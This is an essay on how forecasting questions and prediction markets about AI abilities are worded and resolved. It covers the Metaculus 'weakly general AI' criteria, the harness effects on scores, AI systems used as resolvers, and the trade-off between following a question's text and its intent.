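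Question creators handle their own interest in the outcome in different ways. Jacob Pfau promised not to trade in his Manifold market on AI forecasters, which is sensible because he might settle it at his own probability estimate. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will judge whether they feel comfortable calling a system AGI (artificial general intelligence), and plans to poll a few AI safety researchers if unsure. The poll would bring in people who know more, but the creator would still choose whom to ask.

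The people who supply the evidence can also have a stake in the outcome, as ian did when testing agents for Grugett's coding market. Judges with a stake are more believable when they rule against their own side. The Olympiad market left the decision to the two bettors, and its YES resolution was easy to accept because Christiano, who had given the lower probability, confirmed it.

Creators can also leave, as happened with Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*. After the creator deleted their account, a commenter asked traders whether the market should copy another one that used a "high quality, adversarial Turing test", in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The sister market, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, originally required a system that could in theory do any intellectual task a person can. In November 2025 a moderator,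 Stralor, added a note tying it to another market. The note gave the resolver something easier to check, but it also somewhat changed the question for traders who had already bet.

Metaculus staff have less reason to favour one answer, and they can re-resolve a question if they learn that a ruling was wrong. However, Metaculus requires stronger evidence for complaints about unclear criteria if nobody raised the problem while forecasting was open. A forecaster who thinks "autonomously" could mean two things is therefore better off asking early.

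### The "weakly general AI" question

One of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus gives roles to developers, its author and a panel. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of the first AI system with four particular abilities. The author is apparently Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the site's two founders. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria, under which a single system must be able to:

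1. reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest;
2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
3. reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
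4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, using "just visual inputs and standard controls".

The question resolves on a direct demonstration or on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can do all this. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the author chooses two AI experts in good faith, and the three of them decide by majority vote.

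The criteria do not mention hints or scaffolds in general, and because the question had not resolved by mid-2026, no final ruling shows how the judges would treat them. A scaffold that read the positions of walls and doors from the game's memory, as Zhang's did for Gemini, would break the rule on visual inputs, but a notebook probably would not. The criteria do not clearly forbid a person from telling the system where to find a key, though it would be hard to say that a system that needed such hints had learned the game.

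#### One system or several?

The system must be "unified", meaning integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while playing. The criteria exclude a set of specialised subsystems "cobbled together" for these tasks.

The question requires one system to pass all four tests, which is easy to overlook when counting successes. In February 2026, Blockchain News covered a tally by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that credited three different models with passing one test each. The tally is good evidence that AI in general had passed three of the tests, but not that any single model had passed all three. A newer model could probably repeat the older models' results, but someone would have to test it or its developers would have to vouch for it.

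Scaffolds make it harder to judge whether a system is unified. A program that sent exam questions to one model and the Atari game to another would be cobbled together. A system whose helpers were copies of the same model, like Zhang's, could reasonably count as unified. The fine-tuned GPT-5 that fergusq imagined would arguably count too, because a single network would do all four tasks and could talk about each of them.

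Traders in the Manifold market on reaching "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 disagreed about which conditions were still unmet. One thought only the Turing test and the requirement for a unified system remained, and called unification "somewhat subjective". Another replied that no AI had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required degree. A third bought M500 of NO because of the game and the unification requirement.

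#### Learning a game in 100 hours

Montezuma's Revenge was hard for earlier game-playing AI because the player must get past many traps before scoring anything, so a program that learns from its score gets little feedback. The phrase "the equivalent of" suggests that 100 copies playing for two hours each would exceed the limit on playing time. But the limit covers only this game, so a developer could train a system for years on similar games and then give it 99 hours with the real one. The criteria also don't mention walkthroughs, which were probably in a language model's training data. The question does address this problem for the SAT, by allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.

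The blog essay about Operator, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020. A panel judging by the spirit of the question might agree, but one following the text could not agree until a system had explored the 24 rooms or its developers had confidently stated that it could.

#### What would a developer have to say?

Accepting developers' statements makes sense for the SAT condition, because outsiders cannot count the exams in a private training set. But developers benefit from announcing a milestone. On Manifold, a trader objected to relying on industry experts, comparing it to "asking the car salesmen how good the car is."

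A statement would also need to address the question's criteria. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that this was a claim about a moment in history, and that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Brockman's remark cannot resolve the question because it did not mention the required tasks, which involve exams, pronouns and Atari games. A developer who wrote "we tested this model on all four tasks and it passed" would come much closer, and the panel would have little to dispute if the developer also published the game's log.

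#### The author and two experts

The two experts can outvote the author, but he picks both. The criteria do not specify what counts as an expert, what evidence the three must see or how much disagreement triggers a vote. They also do not name a successor for the author, although forecasting can stay open until January 1, 2200. Metaculus may replace an unavailable member of a Resolution Council, and it would probably do the same here.

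The question resolves to the day when someone first publicly described the qualifying system and its capabilities, not the day of the panel's ruling. If the panel decided in 2029 that a model announced in 2027 had qualified, the answer would be the date in 2027. Forecasters therefore need to predict how strict the panel will be, but not how long it will take. One 2026 Metaculus listing gave a median of September 2027 and a range from September 2026 to November 2029. Some of that spread may come from different readings of the criteria.

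Victor Li, who created the Manifold market on weak AGI, made the outcome depend even more on the judges' opinion. Li would resolve it YES only if Li thought a system qualified and most industry experts agreed. When asked whether the market could resolve YES if nobody had attempted the Turing test, Li repeated the rule about experts and did not require an attempt. Li expected AI to qualify as weak AGI by the market's deadline but bet on NO, doubting that the experts would recognise it. A trader who took the market's price as the probability of weak AGI would therefore have misread it, because Li was betting on what experts would say.

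### When the developer's report is the answer

A question can also avoid arguments about evidence by asking what a company will report. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) concerned Model Autonomy, one of the categories in which OpenAI graded its models for dangerous abilities. For the question to resolve YES, OpenAI had to report a system with a "pre-mitigation" rating (one given before safety measures) of Medium or higher by the end of 2025. It resolved YES, and only seven people made forecasts.

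A resolver needs only OpenAI's published rating to settle this question, not logs. The event being forecast is OpenAI's statement itself, so the answer would be YES even if an outside expert thought OpenAI had graded the model too highly. In the weakly general AI question, by contrast, a developer's statement is evidence of an ability. Metaculus recognises both types of question but notes that question writers often leave it unclear which they intend. The words "reported by OpenAI" make it clear in this case.

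The rating doesn't show whether an agent completed any particular task alone. It also depends on OpenAI's own definition of Medium, which the company could change. A company may even have reason to understate a dangerous ability, because a higher rating can bring extra safety work and bad publicity. Companies are tempted to exaggerate when the claim is about achieving AGI, but OpenAI did not claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI, and a Metaculus question about this, with 121 forecasters, resolved NO.

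### One model, two scores

The owner of a test can run an agent on tasks the developer has not seen and keep its own logs. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on a reasoning test of unfamiliar, game-like environments. The tasks came from an unpublished set, and the run cost about $26,000. ARC Prize used its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects.

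*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. A question asking whether an AI would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-3 would resolve YES based on that score and NO based on its other score. ARC Prize could verify both scores, and it would still be unclear which one should decide the question.

Constantin's headline slightly overstates the harness's role, since no harness would score anything without a model. The two scores show that changing the harness raised this model's score by about 37 points. Running a much weaker model in OpenAI's harness would help to show how much the score depends on the harness, as the comparison of Gemini models did for Pokémon.

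Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. Epoch AI changed its labels for solved mathematics problems while markets depended on them. Corrections by a test's owner usually improve the data, but criteria need to specify the date on which the resolver reads the number and whether later corrections count.

### Ten research papers out of twenty

Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* has a panel of three judges rule directly on human help. The panel will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. The market resolves YES if the panel finds that an AI agent produced at least ten of them from a single high-level goal. The agent must have done everything from the literature review to the writing, while people only approved, rejected or "minimally" redirected its work at natural stopping points.

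The creator gives a scene for each answer:

- In the YES scene, a person asks an agent to investigate how a certain type of model improves with size on programming tasks, and walks away. Hours later the agent returns with results, graphs and a draft. The person says "also try it on math," and the agent continues.
- In the NO scene, a person uses Claude Code heavily but rewrites prompts every few minutes, catches errors, redesigns experiments after seeing results and makes the real scientific judgments.

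For cases between these examples, the judges ask whether the person's whole hands-on contribution could be condensed into fewer than ten short instructions. A project would fail this test if the person needed dozens of exchanges with the agent, debugged alongside it, or made important decisions at every step, even if the agent did 80% of the typing.

The word "condense" is risky because, after a week of conversation, a researcher knows which advice was useful and can often summarise it in five sentences. The summary would omit the wrong turns and the timing of each message, and an agent given those five sentences at the start might still fail. Counting the messages people sent would be stricter and easier to check in a log. The count would still exclude any failed projects, since a laboratory could give 50 agents one instruction each and publish the best paper.

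The creator has a $1,000 bet on NO against Geby Jaff, founder of Archivara, and says they will also trade in the market. They have promised to follow the judges' votes, which is a good safeguard if the judges are independent. But the market listed only one judge by name, a user called SemioticRivalry, and the other two as "TBD". It also did not specify who would choose the top 20 papers or how. Because of the bet, the creator should not choose the remaining judges or the papers alone.

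Missing evidence will probably be a bigger problem than bias. A research paper describes its experiments and results, but seldom includes every prompt. Some authors will understate the AI's part to protect their own credit, and others will overstate it for publicity. Suppose agents produced 12 of the 20 papers in the required way, but there is only a 70% chance for each that the authors supply enough evidence. If the judges answer NO whenever they cannot tell, they will approve 8.4 papers on average. The chance that they approve at least ten is only about 25%, although the true answer is YES. The market price of 11% therefore has to reflect both the state of AI research and how well researchers document the AI's part.

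A majority vote helps with honest mistakes. If each judge is right about a paper 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of the three will be right roughly 90% of the time. But if all three read the same misleading description of how the authors worked, their errors will not be independent, and the vote will be little better than one judge's opinion.

### AI systems as resolvers

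Several AI resolvers can all be wrong for the same reason. Bosse and colleagues used three agents that ran on Gemini 3 Pro and searched the web, one with a different prompt. When the three did not all agree, a fourth agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, acted as a tiebreaker. In January 2026 this system resolved 1,499 questions that the researchers' AI had written the previous autumn.

The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions. The two with the same prompt disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the third about 100 times, so the wording of the instructions affected some rulings. The expert who checked 100 rulings by hand found four errors. One YES should have been NO, one NO should have been YES, and two questions should have been annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

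That accuracy is good, since a resolver that always answered NO would have been right only about 70% of the time. But the questions were unusually suitable for an AI resolver. The researchers started with 14,073 drafts and kept only those that passed several checks, including whether an AI agent could "very certainly" resolve the question. None of the 12 topics was AI agents, and they did not test claims about autonomy, so the accuracy figure can't be carried over to a question about whether somebody helped the agent.

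The errors that did occur are worrying. The system caught only one of the three annulments in the expert's sample, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. For a question about an unassisted run, a snippet might be little more than a headline containing the word "autonomously".

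In *hurtling through 2026*, Ajeya Cotra scored forecasts, including one about making games from a short prompt. Two AI models rated this forecast as probably having come true early, citing games that sellers advertised as almost entirely made by AI. Cotra suspected that most of the games had involved more human iteration than advertised.

An AI resolver could be more useful with private logs than with public headlines, because it can search the whole record of a long run for places where somebody supplied an idea or changed a prompt. If OpenAI gave a resolver the 2.7 million messages its agents exchanged on Navier–Stokes, and the resolver wrongly flagged one in a thousand, a person would have about 2,700 false alarms to check, which would take 45 hours at a minute each. That is too much work for a play-money market but reasonable for a million-dollar prize.

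## When the written criteria and the intended question differ

Even with a complete log of a run, a resolver may doubt that the criteria give the right answer. In a mistaken YES, an agent meets the criteria without having the ability people cared about, like the imaginary Pokémon program that picks from 256 prepared lists of button presses. *Best practices*, a guide for question writers, calls such cases "spurious resolutions". The opposite error is a mistaken NO, in which an agent has the ability but doesn't meet the criteria, perhaps because they require a log and its developer kept none.

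Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a market on the betting site Tradesports that mistakenly resolved NO. The market was on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace, and the department declined to say whether it had.

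### Ten forecasts about ability

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts in Planned Obsolescence about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She paired an easier task with a harder one in each of five areas: playing games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. She gave each easier task about an 80% chance and each harder one about 20%.

Where a direct test was impractical, Cotra planned to rely on friends who understood AI well. If cost mattered, she imagined a computing budget similar to what a person would charge for the same job. She reviewed all ten forecasts in August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Nobody had money or mana at stake, so the informal wording did no harm, but many markets use similar wording.

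Cotra's forecast that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad was easy to judge, because several systems got perfect scores in July. For four of the other forecasts, the answer depends on how much people may help or on what the AI must do itself.

The Pokémon forecast required an AI to play at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, in a generic scaffold with no more "hand-holding" than Claude's Pokémon scaffold. Cotra counted this as achieved after Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable finished their games. But the developer had changed Claude's scaffold that spring, and the forecast did not specify a version. Opus 4.7 played in the same scaffold that set the limit, so it would have met that part of the condition even if the developer had added a complete map. Defining the limit by a dated copy of the scaffold would have prevented this.

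"At least as well" is also unclear. Fable took about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from a child's time, while Opus 4.7 took months. She preferred to compare computation. By her rough estimates, a child's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a leading model uses 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. One second of the child's thinking therefore takes about as much computation as 2,500 tokens, and a model averaging fewer tokens per second than that over the same 50 hours would have used less computation than the child. She explained in Planned Obsolescence in August that she was mainly interested in how well AI learns during play. Someone reading the forecast in January could reasonably have expected her to count hours or mistakes instead.

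The AI had to make a visual novel, a simple game in which the player reads a story and makes choices, from a single high-level paragraph. The game had to offer two hours of play and match the worst visual novels that still find dozens of buyers. Cotra doubted that most of the games sold as AI-made had come from a single paragraph, but she thought a good general-purpose scaffold could probably produce one that met all her criteria, though nobody had clearly demonstrated this.

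The AI had to organise a child's party for about 20 guests within a budget, including the invitations, replies, food, cake and decorations. Fable thought an AI had probably done this without anyone documenting it. Sol doubted it. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but called the forecast unclear. She thought it might be possible with more scaffold work and computing than anyone would want to put into a child's party.

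Cotra's budget rule doesn't settle this, because it covers computing but not the time a parent spends on the scaffold. Suppose a party planner charges $300 and an agent costs $40 to run but takes ten hours to set up. The agent would be within the budget but useless to most parents. Cotra was much surer that no AI had organised a whole wedding, the harder of the two tasks, because people would pay for that and she would have heard about it.

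**A publishable paper.** The harder mathematics forecast was that AI would "from scratch, write a paper" that a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra announced that AI had beaten this forecast. Several people replied that agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. She then called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because in January she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. If the agents could not write the paper, a strict resolver would have to answer NO, because the forecast requires AI to write it.

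### Three chances in one price

Cotra's forecasts are mostly about ability, but the price of a market usually combines three chances:

P(YES) = P(ability) × P(qualifying demonstration, given the ability) × P(acceptance, given the demonstration).

Suppose a trader is 80% sure that some agent will be able to plan the party by the deadline. If one can, the trader sees a 60% chance that somebody will produce a run that meets the criteria, and a 75% chance that the resolver will then accept it. The trader's chance of YES is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 36%. Another trader could reach the same 36% from a 50% chance of the ability, a 90% chance of a demonstration and an 80% chance of acceptance. A reader can't tell from the price alone that the two traders disagree greatly about whether an agent will be able to plan the party.

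The formula also needs a correction for a mistaken YES. If the first trader thinks there is a 25% chance of a YES even when no agent has the ability, this adds 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 points, for a total of 41%. (An able agent might also get a YES from a run that broke the rules, which would add a little more.)

With these numbers, the ruling should only slightly change the trader's confidence that the ability exists. A YES should raise it from 80% to 0.36/0.41, or 88%, and a NO should lower it to 0.44/0.59, or 75%.

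Stricter evidence rules make a YES stronger evidence of the ability, but they don't make a NO more informative. Suppose the criteria require a full public log. The chance of a qualifying demonstration falls to 30%, because most people who plan a party won't publish a log. The chance of acceptance rises to 95%, and the chance of a mistaken YES falls to 5%. The overall chance of YES is then about 24%. The trader would be 96% confident in the ability after a YES and still 75% confident after a NO.

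Copying a forecast about ability into a market that requires a demonstration is therefore a mistake. Someone who shared Cotra's 80% forecast would pay M80 for 100 YES shares that were worth M41 under the first set of rules and M24 under the second.

### The case for following the text

1. The written criteria are the only account of the question that all forecasters share.
2. Careful readers agree about what a text says more often than about what its author meant.
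3. If the resolver may depart from the text, people have to forecast the resolver's opinion, and their forecasts convey less about AI.
4. A resolver who may appeal to intent can favour the answer they bet on or hoped for, perhaps without noticing.
5. The resolver should therefore follow the text, even when the result looks wrong.

*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* supports the third premise with a Manifold market about a button that could take down the homepage of LessWrong, a discussion site. Traders bet on how much of a certain day would pass before somebody pressed it. Somebody did within a few hours, but only because a bug let unauthorised users press it. The creator decided that this didn't count, and the price moved against traders who had relied on the wording of the market's title. The creator later annulled the market.

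Critics of Metaculus' AGI questions suspect that many forecasters react to the title and never study the criteria, which consist largely of short tasks. A system could pass all of these and still be unable to do most office jobs. A very capable system could also fail the Turing test because it refuses a request in a way that reveals it is a machine. Others reply that regular Metaculus users are used to gaps between titles and criteria. Neither side had data on how many people read the criteria. If half the forecasters predict when the event in the title will happen and say around 2036, while the other half predict when the criteria will be met and say around 2028, the median could be a date that hardly anyone believes in.

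Even a strict resolver needs common sense, which also weakens the second premise. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. Readers understand that the bombings of 1945 don't count, although the wording doesn't exclude them.

Strict rules can also make people forecast something irrelevant. In the missile market, traders had to predict whether a government department would comment. A real-money market on Kalshi about student debt defined "broad-based debt relief" carefully but required the relief to come through a law or an executive order. The government used another route, and traders who had correctly predicted the relief lost their money.

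The fourth premise is the hardest to answer, especially on Manifold, where creators can trade in their own markets. If the text is fixed, other people can at least see when a creator has departed from it.

### The case for following the intent

1. People ask forecasting questions because they want to learn something, such as when agents will be able to do research alone.
2. No author can foresee every scaffold and every kind of human help that will exist in a few years.
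3. When an unforeseen case separates the text from the purpose, following the text answers a question nobody wanted to ask.
4. An honest resolver can usually tell what the purpose was.
5. The resolver should therefore follow the purpose.

David Manheim makes a version of this argument in *Systematizing Epistemics*, with a comparison to accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules, which need constant updating as companies find ways around them. International accounting relies more on general principles, which are harder to evade but require people to trust the accountants. Manheim thinks question writers have put most of their effort into rules and left the principles unstated.

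The third premise leaves out that people learn from a forecast before the ruling. Gil points out that traders in the missile market seem to have forecast the launch itself, so people who wanted to know about it got useful forecasts, and the traders lost money because the written criteria differed from the intended question. If the traders had expected the department to stay silent, they would have bet on NO, and the person asking would have learned little about missiles. A strict ruling mostly harms later markets, where traders who remember it will focus more on technicalities.

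Cotra's paper forecast is a good test of the fourth premise. Her account of what she was thinking in January is believable, but nobody else could have checked it, and a trader who had bet on the words "write a paper" could reasonably have complained. People can also want different things from the same question. A mathematician might care only about the proof, while a journal editor would care whether an AI can submit a readable manuscript.

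In reply to a critic, Manheim proposed a compromise in which intent decides between readings when the wording is unclear but doesn't change the answer when the wording is clear. The critic correctly objected that people disagree about what is clear, but the rule still settles many cases. It would allow Cotra to compare computing in her Pokémon forecast, since "at least as well" has no single meaning. It would not allow her to drop the writing from the paper forecast, or to accept a visual novel that took 30 rounds of human feedback. It wouldn't help with the party forecast, because the missing information there is about what agents have done or could do, rather than what the criteria mean.

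This compromise seems better than either rule alone, provided the author writes down the question's purpose before anyone forecasts. A sentence such as "This question is about the mathematics, and people may rewrite the paper" would have settled Cotra's hardest case.

### Clarifying the criteria later

Clarifying a question while it is still open can fix unclear wording, but some traders may lose by it. Suppose a trader pays M60 for 100 YES shares, believing the question allows scaffolds built for the task. The creator then announces that only generic scaffolds count, and the price falls to 35%. The trader has lost M25 on paper without being wrong about AI, and holders of NO shares have gained.

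Metaculus prefers to clarify a question soon after it opens, when forecasters can still revise their predictions without hurting their scores much. It may also clarify a question later if the criteria contradict each other, or if it can add detail without substantially changing the meaning. Sketchy clarified the rules about Pokémon scaffolds while Gemini was already playing, when each ruling could decide which forecasters won.

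Traders also have a reason not to ask for clarification early. The creator's answer is public, so others may profit from it before the trader who asked. A trader who spots an ambiguity can profit more by guessing the answer and betting before asking. Some ambiguities therefore stay hidden until the creator has to rule on them.

Another of Cotra's harder forecasts, about the card game Slay the Spire 2, gained a few easily missed words between January and August. The January text compared the AI with "a top player", but the version quoted in the August review adds "who's been playing for 50 hours". The longer version is clearer and probably easier to satisfy. The change didn't affect the outcome, because the AI results Cotra found were too weak under either version, even with a scaffold designed for the game. In a market, the added words could have moved mana from NO holders to YES holders.

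### Annulling the question

At Metaculus' historical annulment rate of about 8%, a person who forecasts on 50 questions can expect about four to go unscored. But annulment rates are a poor measure of disputes over meaning. In the sample of AI-written questions that Bosse and colleagues had checked by hand, all three annulments were due to missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one figure, and the other two questions relied on sources that never published what the criteria required.

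Annulling a question can discard a lot of forecasting work. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) was about orders placed through major AI interfaces before 2026. About 1,300 people forecast on it, and their combined forecast stood at 75% when Metaculus annulled it on January 30, 2025, 20 days after it opened, so none of them received a score. The early annulment did save them from spending another 11 months on the question.

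Daniel Reeves, whose maths market raised the same problem, argues in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that annulment should be a last resort. He imagines a market creator who bets everything on aliens arriving by Christmas and collects if they do, but otherwise starts a debate about what "aliens" means and suggests that refunding everyone would be fairest. A commenter added that ordinary traders can do something similar by betting on the more profitable reading of an unclear rule and demanding an annulment if the creator rejects it.

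Reeves suggests that annulling a question may be the least unfair choice when the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whichever way the event turned out. Questions about unassisted agents usually don't meet this condition, because disputes about help arise almost entirely after an apparent success. If no agent comes close to finishing the task, the question resolves NO without dispute. Annulling the disputed questions therefore removes possible YES resolutions and hardly any NOs.

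Suppose there is a 30% chance of a clear success, a 20% chance of a success with disputed help and a 50% chance of no success. If the creator will annul the market in the disputed case, traders get their mana back, so the fair price depends only on the other two outcomes and is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%. If the creator will instead resolve the disputed case NO, the fair price is 30%, and if the creator will resolve it YES, the fair price is 50%. Traders therefore need to know in advance how the creator will handle the disputed case.

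Forecasters could also bet on whether a question will be annulled. Gil describes a prediction market, Augur, that sells contracts that pay out if a question turns out to be invalid. People can take a high price for these contracts as a warning that the question is badly written. However, scammers profited from an older version of Augur by deliberately creating invalid questions.

### Settling between YES and NO

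When something partly or arguably happened, Reeves considers it fairer to resolve the question to a probability than to annul it, because traders who were nearly right keep part of their winnings. In the example above, resolving the disputed case to 50% would make the fair price 40%. Metaculus does not offer probability resolutions for yes-or-no questions.

A percentage works best if the criteria define what it measures. An agent might get 50% because it did half the work or because there was an even chance that it had worked entirely alone, and someone who later reads only the settlement can't tell which the resolver meant. The resolver also needs to get the direction right, as the confusion over Reeves's proposed 25% showed. For the party, settling at 50% would reasonably summarize Cotra's uncertainty, but only in a market that had promised to settle on ability without a demonstration.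 After singer's blindfold test failed for lack of a voice interface, a similar settlement would have rewarded people who bet on a demonstration that never took place.

### Asking several questions

An author who cares about both ability and human help can ask about them separately. For the visual novel, a set of questions might all use the same deadline, judge and standard of quality, and differ only in the help they allow:

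| Help allowed after the first paragraph | Price |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Up to ten short messages | 45% |
| Any feedback, as long as the AI makes the whole game | 70% |

Any game that qualifies for one row also qualifies for the rows below it, so the difference between two prices is the chance traders give to a game qualifying only for the lower row. Traders see a 20% chance that an agent will succeed with a few messages but that none will succeed without any. A single question about a game made "autonomously" would not show this difference. Cotra's paired forecasts vary the size of the job, from a party to a wedding, but allow the same help for both.

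Several questions take more work to write than one and divide forecasters' attention, and Gil warns that people may lose interest in questions that seem too far from the main one. Metaculus can put related questions on one page as a question group, which makes inconsistent forecasts easier to notice. It still scores each question separately and does not force the forecasts to be consistent, so the forecast probability of "none" could be higher than that of "up to ten".

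Forecasters can also ask a second question about whether the first one's criteria match its intent. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves YES if a system satisfies Metaculus' criteria but the market's creator thinks it would be absurd to call that system AGI. Traders put the probability of this at 76%, though they had bet very little mana on it.
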